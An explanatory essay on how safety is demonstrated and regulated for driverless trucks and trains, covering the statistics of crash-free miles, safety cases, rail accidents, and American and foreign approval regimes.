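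In Singapore on 15 November 2017, a train stopped behind another at Joo Koon station, then moved off and hit it. Torque, a Singapore motoring magazine, reports that 36 passengers and two staff were injured. The line was getting a moving-block system from the French company Thales, which uses software to keep a protective "bubble" around each train. Stomp's *Joo Koon train collision* reports investigators' early finding that a faulty signalling circuit had removed the front train's protection, so the rear train's equipment treated the front train as three cars long instead of six.

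Khaw (2018), in *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*, blamed the accident on a flaw in the software's logic that appeared only when several faults occurred in a particular order. Thales had not anticipated that order, and neither the controllers nor the drivers knew that a train could lose its bubble. The second train's driver had an emergency stop button but could not press it in time. In the later *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*, he attributed the accident to complications from running the old and new signalling together. Thales corrected the software and built a simulator in Singapore to test it under local conditions.

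Much less is certain about the Pilbara collision of 13 May 2024, in which one of Rio Tinto's driverless trains hit a line of stationary wagons. The impact derailed 22 wagons, according to Mining Monthly, and Rio Tinto reported no injuries. The Mining and Energy Union believes that controllers sent an override to the wrong train. It says Rio Tinto had only recently introduced the override, in response to an earlier collision. A supervisor was supposed to check each override. On a train with a driver, the brakes would have come on unless the driver responded within 30 seconds. The union says controllers should never have sent the override to a driverless train, because it was not meant for autonomous mode.

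No official finding has confirmed or refuted this account. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau decided not to follow up the collision. ONRSR's *Annual Report 2023-24* says the rail regulator was investigating whether the way Rio Tinto managed changes had affected the safety of the autonomous system. ONRSR's *Annual Report 2024-2025* does not include the case in its key investigations and outcomes.

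All three collisions followed a change to the railway, if the union is right that Rio Tinto had added an override. Workers had replaced part of the Fort Totten track circuit five days before the collision there, and Singapore was halfway through replacing its signalling. The original safety arguments may have been sound for the railways as they were before these changes.

The collisions also show that a SIL is a design target, not a measurement. A function that is supposed to fail once in 11,000 years can fail repeatedly if something the calculation left out goes wrong. Still, investigators in Washington and Singapore could trace each failure to a particular circuit or sequence of events and tell other railways what to look for. When a neural network misses a pedestrian, engineers may not be able to find such a specific cause, so they often have to retrain it on similar examples and test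 whether the problem is gone.

### How many miles would be enough?

If developers can't prove that a truck will drive safely, they might try to measure its safety, but this is difficult because fatal crashes are rare even with human drivers.

Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of having none in m miles is

e^(−λm)

If a truck fleet has λ fatal crashes per mile on average, its chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−λm). For a fleet that has done so, the highest rate reasonably consistent with its record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. Setting e^(−λm) = 0.05 gives λm = 2.996, so the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 3/m, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

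American heavy trucks are involved in roughly 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless trucks are no worse, a developer would need 3 ÷ (1.5/100 million), or 200 million miles, without a fatal crash. Other benchmarks give longer distances:

| Benchmark | Rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no fatal crash |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy trucks, all roads | About 1.5 fatal crashes | 200 million |
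| All US traffic, 2025 | About 1.1 deaths | 270 million |
| All traffic on interstates | Roughly 0.6 deaths | 500 million |

The last two rows count deaths. One crash can kill several people, so the distances between fatal crashes would be slightly longer. Highway trucks do most of their driving on interstates, America's safest roads, so the average for all roads is an easier standard for them to meet than the interstate figure.

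Aurora's trucks had driven about 440,000 driverless miles by June 2026, or 0.2 percent of the shortest distance in the table. They had no fatal crashes, which puts the upper limit on their fatal crash rate at about 680 per 100 million miles, more than 450 times the rate for human truck drivers. Nobody thinks the trucks are that dangerous, but they haven't driven far enough to rule it out. A truck 100 times as dangerous as a human driver would have about an even chance of covering 440,000 miles without a fatal crash.

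The test is also hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three fatal crashes in 200 million miles, so it would have only a 5 percent chance of having none. To have an 80 percent chance of passing, the trucks would need to be about 13 times safer than human drivers. One fatal crash would raise the required distance to about 316 million miles, though it wouldn't prove that the trucks were unsafe.

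Driving 200 million miles at 40,000 miles a month would take more than 400 years. With 200 trucks each driving 4,000 miles a week, it would take just under five years, and with 2,000 trucks about six months. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made a similar calculation for self-driving cars in 2016 and concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before they put the cars into use. The same is true of trucks, because driverless trucks will cover enough miles only when they are already common.

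Railways can't show that they meet their targets this way either. To demonstrate even the looser limit of SIL 4, a railway would need 300 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or about 34,000 years for a single unit. Railway engineers accept the target because they can examine the design and prove how the software behaves. Truck developers need some other evidence to make up for the miles they lack.

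### Building the argument from scenarios

Engineers combine the evidence for a truck's safety in a safety case. The top claim is usually that the truck is acceptably safe to drive without a human on stated roads in stated conditions. Engineers divide this into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. For instance, the claim that the truck will stop safely after a tyre bursts might rest on blowouts on a test track, simulations with traffic in the next lane, and an inspection of the backup steering. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists topics that a safety case should cover but does not set a pass mark for driving.

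Much of the evidence about driving comes from scenarios, such as a car cutting in front of the truck. The gap, speeds, braking rate and road surface can all vary, and if six such features can each take ten values, one cut-in has a million versions. Developers can run perhaps a few dozen a day on a test track, so they run most of them in simulation.

The results can, in principle, replace some of the missing miles. If situation i occurs fᵢ times in 100 million miles and the truck has a fatal crash in a fraction pᵢ of cases, the expected number of fatal crashes is the sum of fᵢ × pᵢ. Here is an example with invented numbers:

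| Situation | Times in 100 million miles | Chance of a fatal crash each time | Expected fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car cuts in closely | 1,000,000 | 1 in 5 million | 0.2 |
| A vehicle has stopped in the lane | 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 |
| A person is walking on the highway | 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 |

The total is 0.6, well below the human rate of 1.5. The rule of three also applies to simulated runs. Showing that the truck fails no more than once in 100,000 encounters with a stopped vehicle therefore takes 300,000 runs without a failure, which is practical on a computer but impossible on a track.

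However, the sum includes only the situations on the list. Suppose the engineers have missed one that happens 100 times in 100 million miles, and the truck handles it so badly that one case in 50 is fatal. That adds two fatal crashes over that distance and takes the total far above the human rate. The Good–Turing method can estimate how often something new will turn up, but not how dangerous it will be.

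The simulator may also be wrong. Simulated rain may not scatter laser light as real rain does, and simulated drivers may be more reasonable than real ones. Developers check by reproducing real events in the simulator and comparing the results. These checks are least convincing for the rare crashes that matter most, because developers have far fewer recordings of them than of ordinary driving.

### What Kodiak's percentage measures

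Kodiak reports its progress towards driverless highway freight as a percentage. Kodiak AI (2026) announced in September that the figure had risen from 84 percent in February 2026 to 93 percent at the end of August. Sina Auto's *KODIAK AI有望年底推出无人驾驶长途运输服务，自动驾驶就绪度指标跃升至96%* (2026) reported 96 percent in early October, and CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026) reported 99 percent by the end of that month.

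Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) explains that this "Autonomy Readiness Measure" is the share of claims and supporting evidence in the safety case that Kodiak itself considers materially complete. A score of 93 percent doesn't mean that a truck is 93 percent safe, and it doesn't show how the truck's crash rate would compare with a human driver's.

The remaining claims may also be the hardest. A safety case with 1,000 claims would still have ten open at 99 percent, and one of those might be that the truck can detect a person on an unlit highway in time to stop. In September Kodiak described the outstanding work as mostly final verification and validation, the stage where engineers would expect to find that something doesn't work. Aurora, which used a measure with the same name, postponed its own launch from late 2024 to April 2025 when its score was already above 90 percent. CFi.CN reports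 that Kodiak will start driverless highway service, initially for the furniture retailer IKEA on Interstate 45, only when the whole safety case is complete.

In December 2026 Kodiak also released a public account of its safety work, its first update since 2020. *Kodiak publishes Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment for driverless trucks* (Guthrie, 2026) presents it as a step towards transparency. According to CFi.CN, the account describes how Kodiak estimates the probability of different accidents and uses a simulation tool called BreakPoint to search for situations that its system handles badly. Searching for failures is more informative than repeating tests the truck is likely to pass. But Kodiak wrote the summary itself, and readers can't use it to check the evidence behind each claim.

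### Crash records and the critics

Outsiders can get some information from crash reports. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety agency, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, and it publishes the data. But the reports don't include the distance each fleet has driven, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate from them. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold the description of what happened. Most automated truck miles have been driven with a supervisor aboard, who may have prevented crashes that the system would have had alone.

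Fault also complicates the comparison. Aurora reports no collisions attributed to its system, whereas human crash rates usually include every collision, regardless of fault. In May 2022, another truck forced one of Waymo's automated trucks off a Texas highway and drove away. That crash would appear in a count of all collisions but not in a count of those the system caused. But police never hear about many minor human crashes, so official figures make human drivers look safer than they are.

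Less serious crashes could provide evidence sooner. American heavy trucks have very roughly 1.6 police-reported crashes per million miles, so a fleet with none in about two million miles would have good evidence that its crash rate is lower. Waymo has made a similar comparison for its robotaxis, reporting about 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles without a human driver than human drivers would have had in the same cities. That is strong evidence for robotaxis in those cities, but no truck developer has enough driverless miles to do the same. A truck could also be very good at avoiding low-speed scrapes and still fail to detect a stopped car at 65 mph.

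Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and main author of UL 4600, argues that a good average safety record would not be enough, because a fleet could have fewer crashes overall and still endanger a particular group, such as road workers or pedestrians. He also objects that companies ask the public to trust safety cases they don't publish. OOIDA, which represents small trucking businesses, also complains about the lack of data.

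Another objection is that people who write a safety case usually already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An official review found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe. They also left more than 40 percent of the hazards open when they handed over the work. Independent assessment is one remedy, and railways already use it for SIL 4 equipment. Gatik announced in 2024 that two outside firms would assess its safety case, but assessors can examine only the hazards and evidence that somebody has thought to look for.

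Developers reply that delay also causes deaths. More than 5,000 people a year die in American crashes involving large trucks, so if driverless trucks are safer, each year of waiting means avoidable deaths. But the safety case still has to show that they are safer. The developers' argument is more persuasive for a small fleet. A fleet of 200 trucks driving a total of about 42 million miles a year would have about 0.6 fatal crashes a year at the human rate, and about three if the trucks were five times as dangerous. A company can therefore collect evidence while limiting the harm if its trucks turn out to be less safe, provided it doesn't expand much faster than the evidence accumulates.

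### New routes and new software

The calculations so far treat every mile alike, but a developer that moves to a new highway has to decide how much its old miles count as evidence of safety there. Railways face a milder version of this question each time they install an existing interlocking at another station. Under EN 50129, the supplier can make the general safety argument for the product once, and each installation then needs only its own argument covering the local layout and how the equipment fits into it. This works because stations differ mostly in their tables of points, signals and routes, which engineers can check line by line.

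A truck developer can do something similar with its map by listing what is different about the new highway, such as steeper hills, dust storms or a border checkpoint, and concentrating its tests on those differences. Evidence about the brakes or the backup computer should carry over almost completely, but evidence about other drivers is less certain to, because no table describes how people merge in El Paso. Kodiak's driverless trucks had worked about 58,000 paid hours in the oilfields by the end of September 2026, according to CFi.CN. Those hours are good evidence about hardware and maintenance, but weak evidence about stopping for a queue at 65 mph.

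On variable routes, this problem is practical as well as statistical. A developer can study the differences for a new highway it plans to use for years, but not for every address a carrier might send a truck to next week. H and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers doubt their route-by-route approach could extend across a whole railway network, and the road network is far larger. A truck with variable routes would need a safety argument about types of road, supported by tests on a sample of each type. That argument would be weaker if the roads the truck later used differed from the sample.

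Software updates raise the same question about time. If a developer releases a new version every three months, 200 trucks will drive about ten million miles on each version, or a twentieth of the 200 million. Under a strict application of the rule of three, the count of miles would restart at zero with every release. That is too strict for an update that only changes how the truck pays for fuel, but it may be about right if the developer has retrained the neural network that detects pedestrians, because retraining can change how the network responds to scenes unrelated to the intended improvement.

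Developers deal with this by running each new version through the whole library of old scenarios and checking whether it does worse on any of them. This is a good way to catch old problems that return, but it can miss new ones, and a fix may not work on the road. In November 2025 Waymo updated its software because its robotaxis had been illegally passing stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The school district reported further violations after the update.

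Engineers who change line 14's software can rerun the proofs to find out which ones no longer hold. They then know which properties the change has preserved, but they still have to check that the new version's assumptions match the railway.

### Trains that have to detect obstacles

Railways lose much of this advantage when they use learned obstacle detection on trains. The Czech railcar EDITA carried passengers for about 3,000 kilometres without a software fault, but by the rule of three, this shows only that faults happen less than about once every 1,000 kilometres. Proving by experience that its cameras met SIL 4 would take 300 million hours, as it would for any other SIL 4 function.

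Hunter and colleagues, supported by Siemens Mobility, propose a seven-step method for building an initial safety case for a driverless Berlin S-Bahn. Engineers first separate physical hazards, such as a person on the track, from digital ones, in which the computer represents the scene wrongly. They then consult drivers and accident reports, rank the hazards, and plan what should happen if the system misses one. The method produces a more careful list of hazards, but the train was still hypothetical, so the researchers could not test whether its detection would be good enough.

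A railway can avoid part of the problem by adding cameras to a line where signals, fences and crossing barriers already provide an acceptable level of safety. If a camera misses a fallen tree, the train is no worse off than it was without the camera. The railway then needs to show only that the cameras don't create new dangers, such as unnecessary emergency stops that injure passengers. But this doesn't work where the railway has relied on a driver to watch the line, for example at an unprotected crossing or when a train proceeds slowly past a failed signal. Safety there depends on the cameras, so engineers need the same kind of evidence about them that truck developers are trying to assemble.

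## Who should approve driverless freight

On most railways, a public regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough before a new kind of train enters service. The manufacturer makes that decision for vehicles on American roads, and the government usually investigates only after something has gone wrong.

### What Australia's regulator accredited

Australia's rail regulator, ONRSR, approved Rio Tinto's use of the AutoHaul system on one railway. The approval did not cover AutoHaul in general, so if BHP bought the same equipment for its own line nearby, it would have to make its own case to the regulator.

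The regulator let Rio Tinto advance in steps, as its head of national operations, Doggett (2018), described in *Regulator approval process for autonomous heavy haul freight trains in Australia*. The regulator first allowed a single movement in a yard, then a series of journeys under controlled conditions, and finally driverless trains across the network, with conditions attached. RailTech's *Rio Tinto gains accreditation for autonomous train operations* (2018) dates the first run with nobody aboard to October 2017, seven months before the full approval. Each step produced evidence for the next, so the regulator never had to judge a driverless railway from documents alone.

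Much of what it examined had little to do with driving software, including level crossings, the protection of track workers, staff training, and how anyone would know that a train had hit something. It also examined whether the system's future maintainers were learning enough from its builders. The central question was whether Rio Tinto had the "competence and capacity to manage risks".

Doggett said approval was difficult because the regulator had no precedent to follow and had to decide which safety standards were suitable and how far to go into technical detail. Costa, the principal engineer on Rio Tinto's project, told National Rail Skills Hub that getting the regulator "across the line" was among the biggest challenges.

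The Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR) continued its work after the approval. Its *Annual Report 2018-2019* (2019) describes its two roles as accrediting operators and enforcing their continuing duty to manage risk. So after the 2024 collision, ONRSR could investigate how Rio Tinto had managed changes to the system. Accreditation had not prevented the collision, but it had made one company responsible for the whole railway.

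### Certifying your own truck

Since the 1960s, American vehicle makers have certified their own products as meeting federal safety standards, without needing government approval before a sale. NHTSA, the vehicle-safety agency, tests some vehicles afterwards, investigates defects and can order recalls. European countries instead use type approval, in which an authority checks a design before anyone can sell it. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Automated Vehicles 3.0* (2018) reaffirmed self-certification for automated vehicles, and the department now wants other countries to recognise it, according to *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026).

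The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and tyres. None sets a level of driving skill for software, so a truck with ordinary controls can meet every standard even if its automated system drives badly. A company needs an exemption only if it leaves out equipment that a standard requires. In the summer of 2026 NHTSA granted Zoox the first exemption for the commercial use of robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals, as Holland & Knight (2026) reported. Aurora's trucks still have steering wheels. No federal official had to approve how they drive, and the federal permission Aurora fought hardest for was to replace warning triangles with flashing lights.

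Under this arrangement, a regulator doesn't have to understand every new design before anyone can use it, developers can correct faults quickly, and the threat of a recall or lawsuit gives them a reason to be careful. But the first sign of a fault may be a crash. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and Cruise began a federal recall in November. The state could act first because it had issued permits it could suspend.

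### Who answers for a truck

Rio Tinto owns the trains, the track and the mines. On a public road, the same responsibilities belong to several organisations:

| Organisation | What it is responsible for |
|---|---|
| Truck maker | Building the truck and certifying that it meets federal standards |
| Developer | The driving system, its map and its software updates |
| Carrier | Maintenance, inspections and loading |
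| Road authority | The surface, signs, lane markings and roadworks |
| State | Registration, licensing, traffic law and policing |

The federal government also divides its work among agencies. *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) explains that NHTSA regulates the driving system as vehicle equipment, while FMCSA oversees the carrier. A third agency sets standards for signs and road markings, and a fourth regulates hazardous cargo.

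Suppose a carrier's truck running Aurora's software drifts out of its lane because a road crew left old markings beside the new ones. The road authority should have removed the old markings, Aurora's software should have handled them, and the carrier may have let a camera get dirty. Each has a duty, but nobody had to show a regulator beforehand that the road, software and maintenance were safe together.

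Prior approval is possible even when responsibility is divided. In the European Union, different companies often own the track and the trains. Regulators authorise the vehicle, certify the company that runs it and separately authorise the manager of the track. A road authority could seek a similar authorisation, but it would have much less evidence to offer, because it doesn't decide who uses the road or when.

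### Crewless trains under American law

The United States also requires approval in advance for its most important railway safety equipment. In September 2008 a commuter train whose engineer had been texting passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The following month Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act, which required automatic train protection, called Positive Train Control by American railways, on main lines that carry passengers or the most toxic chemicals.

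The equipment has to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, entry into work zones and movement through wrongly set points. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had to certify each railway's system. Congress set a 2015 deadline but later extended it. The railways spent more than $10 billion on the work. The mandate covers only about 42 percent of the network, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements (New Technology and Automated Operations)* (2024).

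#### The crew-size rule

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026) gives the history of the rule on train crew size. The average crew shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, with no federal minimum. FRA proposed one in 2016, after the Lac-Mégantic disaster, but withdrew it in 2019, saying its data did not show one-person crews to be less safe. It also tried to block state laws on crew size. Another federal court threw out that decision in 2021, and FRA proposed a new rule the next year. It received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5 percent of them in favour.

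The final rule took effect in June 2024. It requires two people on most trains but allows exceptions:

- Small and medium-sized railways can use one person after notifying FRA, as long as the train doesn't carry hazardous materials. If they had already run one-person trains for two years, they can continue even with hazardous materials.
- The largest railways need special approval. They must submit a risk assessment, wait while the public comments for 60 days, and satisfy FRA that one person would be "as safe or safer than" two. FRA normally decides within 120 days, and a successful railway must report its safety data every year.

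The railways sued, and on 11 August 2026 they lost by two votes to one. They argued that FRA had reversed its 2019 position without good evidence and had underestimated the cost. According to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*, the majority replied that the 2019 position could not count as agency policy because the courts had struck it down, and that a rule allowing a way to operate with one person would naturally cost less than a rule that didn't. Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented on both points. The railways said they were considering their options.

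The judges decided only that FRA had acted within its powers and reasonably explained its decision, a standard that heavily favours the agency. They did not find that two-person crews are safer than one-person crews.

A railway that wants to run a train with nobody aboard also needs a waiver from the crew rule. For any equipment that doesn't meet existing rules, it needs another waiver or a change in the law. FRA wrote most of those rules assuming a person would operate the train.

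#### Parallel Systems and Intramotev

Two start-ups are trying to win approval through this process for small vehicles instead of long trains. Parallel Systems, founded by former SpaceX engineers, builds battery-powered wheel units that carry a container between them without a locomotive. In early 2025 FRA approved tests on two short railways in Georgia. The tests will proceed in stages, as AutoHaul's did, starting well away from other trains.

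Intramotev, of St. Louis, makes a self-propelled rail car called the TugVolt, which can travel alone, push other cars or ride in an ordinary train. The TugVolt has worked in mines and industrial plants, where FRA's rules did not apply. Progressive Railroading's *Intramotev to develop first federally regulated case for autonomous rail cars* describes the company's first project under those rules, on the railway owned by the city of Columbia, Missouri. The city has two locomotives, built in 1965 and 1979, and a 21-mile connection to the national network. A federal grant of $16 million will pay for two TugVolts and track repairs.

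The first car should arrive in early to mid 2027 and will run between a freight yard and local customers. After the second arrives, the cars will also spread ballast for 36,000 new sleepers. The project is meant to give FRA its first safety and performance record for the technology. Intramotev's chief executive, Tim Luchini, sees Columbia as a template for the country's 600 or more short railways. It could well be one, since many of them are just as small. Evidence from two cars on a quiet local line would be much less useful to a company that wanted to send a two-mile train across Nebraska.

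### Do trucks get easier treatment?

Railways complain that the same federal department helps trucks go driverless while requiring two-person crews on trains. Research commissioned by their trade group, the Association of American Railroads, estimated that platooning, in which trucks follow one another closely under automatic control, could cut trucking costs by around 29 percent and shift tens of millions of tons of freight from rail to road. Platooning has made little progress since, but driverless trucks could take freight from rail in the same way.

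FRA answered that the railways were assuming technology they didn't have. Positive Train Control can't do everything a crew does, even with extra software, and FRA said no American railway had yet shown that it was ready to run trains reliably without crews. FRA also expected the rule to cost less than the railways feared and not to push freight onto the roads.

The agency may be right about the technology, but its reply confirms that railways and trucking companies face different burdens of proof. A large railway has to persuade FRA that removing one of two people won't make a train less safe. Aurora removed the only person driving its trucks on its own judgement. If it had needed to show first that the trucks were as safe as human drivers, their mileage would have been too low to prove it. The difference is hard to justify by the danger to the public, since American trucks are involved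 in far more deaths than trains per ton-mile of freight.

In *Congress Should Support Innovation in Freight Rail, Not Stand in Its Way* (2026), ITIF, a think tank that favours new technology, also accuses FRA of protecting jobs. It says that under the previous administration the agency delayed or refused waivers partly for that reason, and proposed requiring applicants to show that their changes would not eliminate jobs. ITIF wants Congress to limit waiver decisions to safety and productivity. That would remove a test that truck developers don't face, though a railway would still need evidence that its system was safe.

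The unions would treat trains and trucks equally by tightening the rules for trucks. Michael Coleman, president of the rail workers' union SMART, called two qualified people on a train "just common sense" after the court's ruling. The main union of locomotive engineers belongs to the Teamsters, who also want a trained person in every heavy automated truck. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Embracing the future* compares state bills that would require a driver in automated trucks to "featherbedding", the old practice of keeping railway jobs that were no longer needed. California's governor vetoed such bills in 2023 and 2024.

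Congress may widen the regulatory gap between trucks and railways. In May 2026 a House committee voted 62 to 2 to approve a highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act. The Washington Examiner's *BUILD America 250 Act* (2026) welcomes its provisions on automated trucks as removing obstacles for the industry. The committee also added the Railway Safety Act to the bill. Progressive Railroading reports that the railways say this act would impose costly requirements without proven benefits.

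### American road rules in late 2026

On 3 September 2026 the Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles. It creates no legal duties, but it settles that for the next few years automated vehicles will have to operate safely on roads as they are. Fischer reports that the department doesn't expect road owners to invest in special equipment for them. The department has therefore declined to copy the controlled tracks of railways. It does plan to share live information about closures, roadworks and shifted lanes across state borders, which would help trucks without giving anyone control of the traffic.

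FMCSA was due to propose the main federal rule on driverless trucks in August 2026 but had not done so when the strategy came out. Lockridge lists what the proposal could change, including the rules on driver qualifications, drug testing, inspections and maintenance. Those rules assume a human driver, and it isn't obvious how a carrier should apply some of them to a truck without one.

NHTSA is also considering its first standards for how well an automated system must drive. The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda listed October 2026 as the date for a first request for comments. NHTSA wants to identify the skills a system needs, the areas where it may drive alone, and tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". Repeatable tests are fair to manufacturers, but developers can prepare for them, so passing would be weaker evidence that a system can handle rare situations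 the tests leave out. Even if the work goes smoothly, binding standards are probably years away.

The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill introduced in early 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case and would limit states' power to set their own performance rules. A 2017 bill of the same name, which excluded heavy trucks, passed the House but not the Senate. The 2026 bill had not become law when the strategy appeared.

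#### Texas and California

For now, the states decide whether a truck can run without a driver. Until 2026, a company in Texas did not need official approval if its vehicles met basic conditions such as insurance. A law passed in 2025 now requires commercial operators of driverless vehicles to get authorisation from the state's motor-vehicle department.

The operator has to state that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails. It also has to give the police and fire services a plan for dealing with the vehicles. The department relies on these statements and doesn't test the driving, so the Texas system is still close to self-certification. The main difference is that the state can now suspend or withdraw an authorisation if a vehicle endangers the public.

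California banned tests of automated vehicles over 10,000 pounds until 28 April 2026. Its first permits for heavy trucks, issued to Aurora and Kodiak in August, require a safety driver. Popa reports that the trucks must also stay off roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less unless taking a direct route between destinations. Developers must complete 500,000 test miles before they can apply to remove the driver, and then another 500,000 before they can start commercial service.

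Those distances are far too short to show that a truck is as safe as a human driver. The requirement is better at keeping out immature systems, because if a truck often needs rescuing, its problems will probably become obvious within half a million miles.

The Teamsters' lawsuit, filed on 5 August, concerns how California made the rules. The union argues that the state did not carry out and publish the legally required study of the economic effects of driverless heavy trucks, and did not properly weigh the danger to other road users. If the union wins, the state may have to repeat the process, but the court may not have ruled on whether the trucks are safe.

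These differences matter to trucks more than to robotaxis, which seldom leave one city. Aurora's route from Fort Worth to Phoenix already crosses three states. If the company extended it to Los Angeles today, each truck would need a safety driver from the California border. The federal strategy encourages states to make their rules more consistent but does not change their powers.

### Germany, Britain and Japan

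Three other countries have passed national laws that require approval before a vehicle can drive itself with nobody aboard:

| | Who approves the vehicle | Who approves where it runs | Who is responsible afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Federal Motor Transport Authority | The authority responsible for the area | Manufacturer, owner and a technical supervisor |
| Britain | Transport Secretary | Transport Secretary, as part of the same authorisation | An authorised company and a licensed operator |
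| Japan | Transport ministry | The prefecture's public safety commission | The permit holder and its supervisor |

Germany's 2021 law lets Level 4 vehicles drive on public roads within a "defined operating area", which can be a single route or a whole district. The owner applies to have the area approved after the federal authority has approved the vehicle. A technical supervisor, who can be in an office, must be able to switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously, because it must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

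Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a named company responsible for how each vehicle drives. The company has to show that the vehicle can travel safely and legally in stated places and circumstances. The government's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent" human drivers, which is higher than the average for all drivers because that average includes drunk and reckless ones. If nobody in the vehicle is responsible for it, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey. Giving the regulator false safety information can be a crime. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. It made permits available earlier for passenger services, but these don't cover freight.

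Japan has issued permits for driverless services since April 2023. Applicants describe the route, the vehicles and how they will supervise them. The first permit went to a service in Eiheiji, where small electric carts follow a buried cable along about two kilometres of a former railway line at up to 12 km/h. This service closely resembles a railway. A truck service from Tokyo to Osaka would pass through at least seven prefectures and might need permission from each.

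### Approving each route

Germany and Japan come closest to approving routes one at a time. An inspector can find a shoulder that is too narrow, a junction with poor visibility or a school beside the road, and can ask people who know the area. Inspecting a route misses hazards that can appear on any road, such as a ladder in the lane, and is a weak test of the software. The approval also goes out of date when the road changes.

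The amount of review work is reasonable for fixed routes. Suppose a review takes 200 hours for a stretch of highway and 10 hours for the roads to a customer's site. A carrier with 10 highway stretches and 20 sites would need 2,200 hours of reviews, a little more than a year's work for one person. A carrier with the same highways and 5,000 sites would need 52,000 hours, a year's work for almost 30 people. Many of those reviews would be for places that a truck visits only once.

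A regulator can reduce the burden by approving individual stretches of road and letting carriers combine them freely into complete journeys. This helps with highways, which many trucks share, but not with the thousands of separate roads where journeys begin and end.

### Approving a class of roads

Approving the driving system for a class of roads, such as dry interstates in the southern states, avoids the separate reviews. Britain's law allows this because an authorisation can describe places by type, and NHTSA's planned tests might lead to something similar. Approval by class suits variable routes best, since a carrier could use any road in the class. It is the only one of the three methods that directly tests how well the system drives in general.

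Approving trucks for a whole class of roads has a weakness, because roads in the same class still differ. Suppose a class includes 1,000 interchanges, and the truck handles the layout of ten of them badly. If the regulator tests it on 100 chosen at random, there is about a 35 percent chance that the sample will miss all ten. Testing on 300 cuts the chance to about 3 percent but costs three times as much. Engineers can do better than random choice by looking for unusual layouts, but only if they already suspect which features will cause the software to fail.

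This method is wasteful for a company with one fixed route, which has to show that its trucks can handle hundreds of interchanges they will never use. The tests may still leave out a difficult exit the trucks take every day. The regulator would also have to repeat at least some of the tests whenever the developer made a major change to the software.

### Approving a safety case and controlling changes

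ONRSR's accreditation of Rio Tinto was a third kind of approval. The regulator judged the company's whole argument for safety, including maintenance, training and emergencies, and expected it to manage later changes properly. Regulators can use this method to find weaknesses that a driving test would never reveal, such as a carrier that lets brakes wear out or remote staff who can't cope with a storm. It also addresses the danger of changes made after approval, which matters because the rail collisions at Fort Totten and Joo Koon both followed changes to the signalling.

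The method still works only for hazards that someone has thought of. It also needs regulators who understand machine learning well enough to challenge developers, and people with that knowledge can usually earn more working for a developer.

Review could also be too slow. FRA allows itself 120 days to decide on a one-person crew, but a truck developer might release new software every 90 days. If each release needed a 120-day review, the next would be ready before the regulator had ruled on the last. Delay can be dangerous as well as expensive when the update fixes a fault. A workable system would let developers install minor changes and urgent repairs at once and report them. Major changes, such as a retrained pedestrian detector, would wait until an independent reviewer had checked the results. Developers would then have a reason to call their changes minor, so the regulator would need to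 inspect a sample of those reported as minor.

A safety case for a fixed route can describe the actual road, but one for variable routes has to describe how the company decides whether a truck can use a road it has never driven. A regulator could approve that procedure once and then audit it. The procedure might require, for example, a recent survey, a check for places to stop and a number of supervised trips, with fewer trips for roads similar to those the fleet already uses. If auditors found trucks on roads that had not met these conditions, the regulator could suspend the company's right to add more roads.

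European railways already combine elements of all three methods. Regulators approve a train for an area that may cover several countries, and the operator must check that the train is compatible with each line before running it there. The operator also needs its own safety certificate. A freight train can therefore vary its route without separate government approval for each one.

The check works because track managers publish the details of each line, such as signalling, the clearance around the track and the weight it can bear. No American register gives truck operators equivalent details for every road, including shoulder widths, sight distances and the condition of lane markings. Federal officials are working on making traffic rules machine-readable, but somebody would still have to measure the roads.
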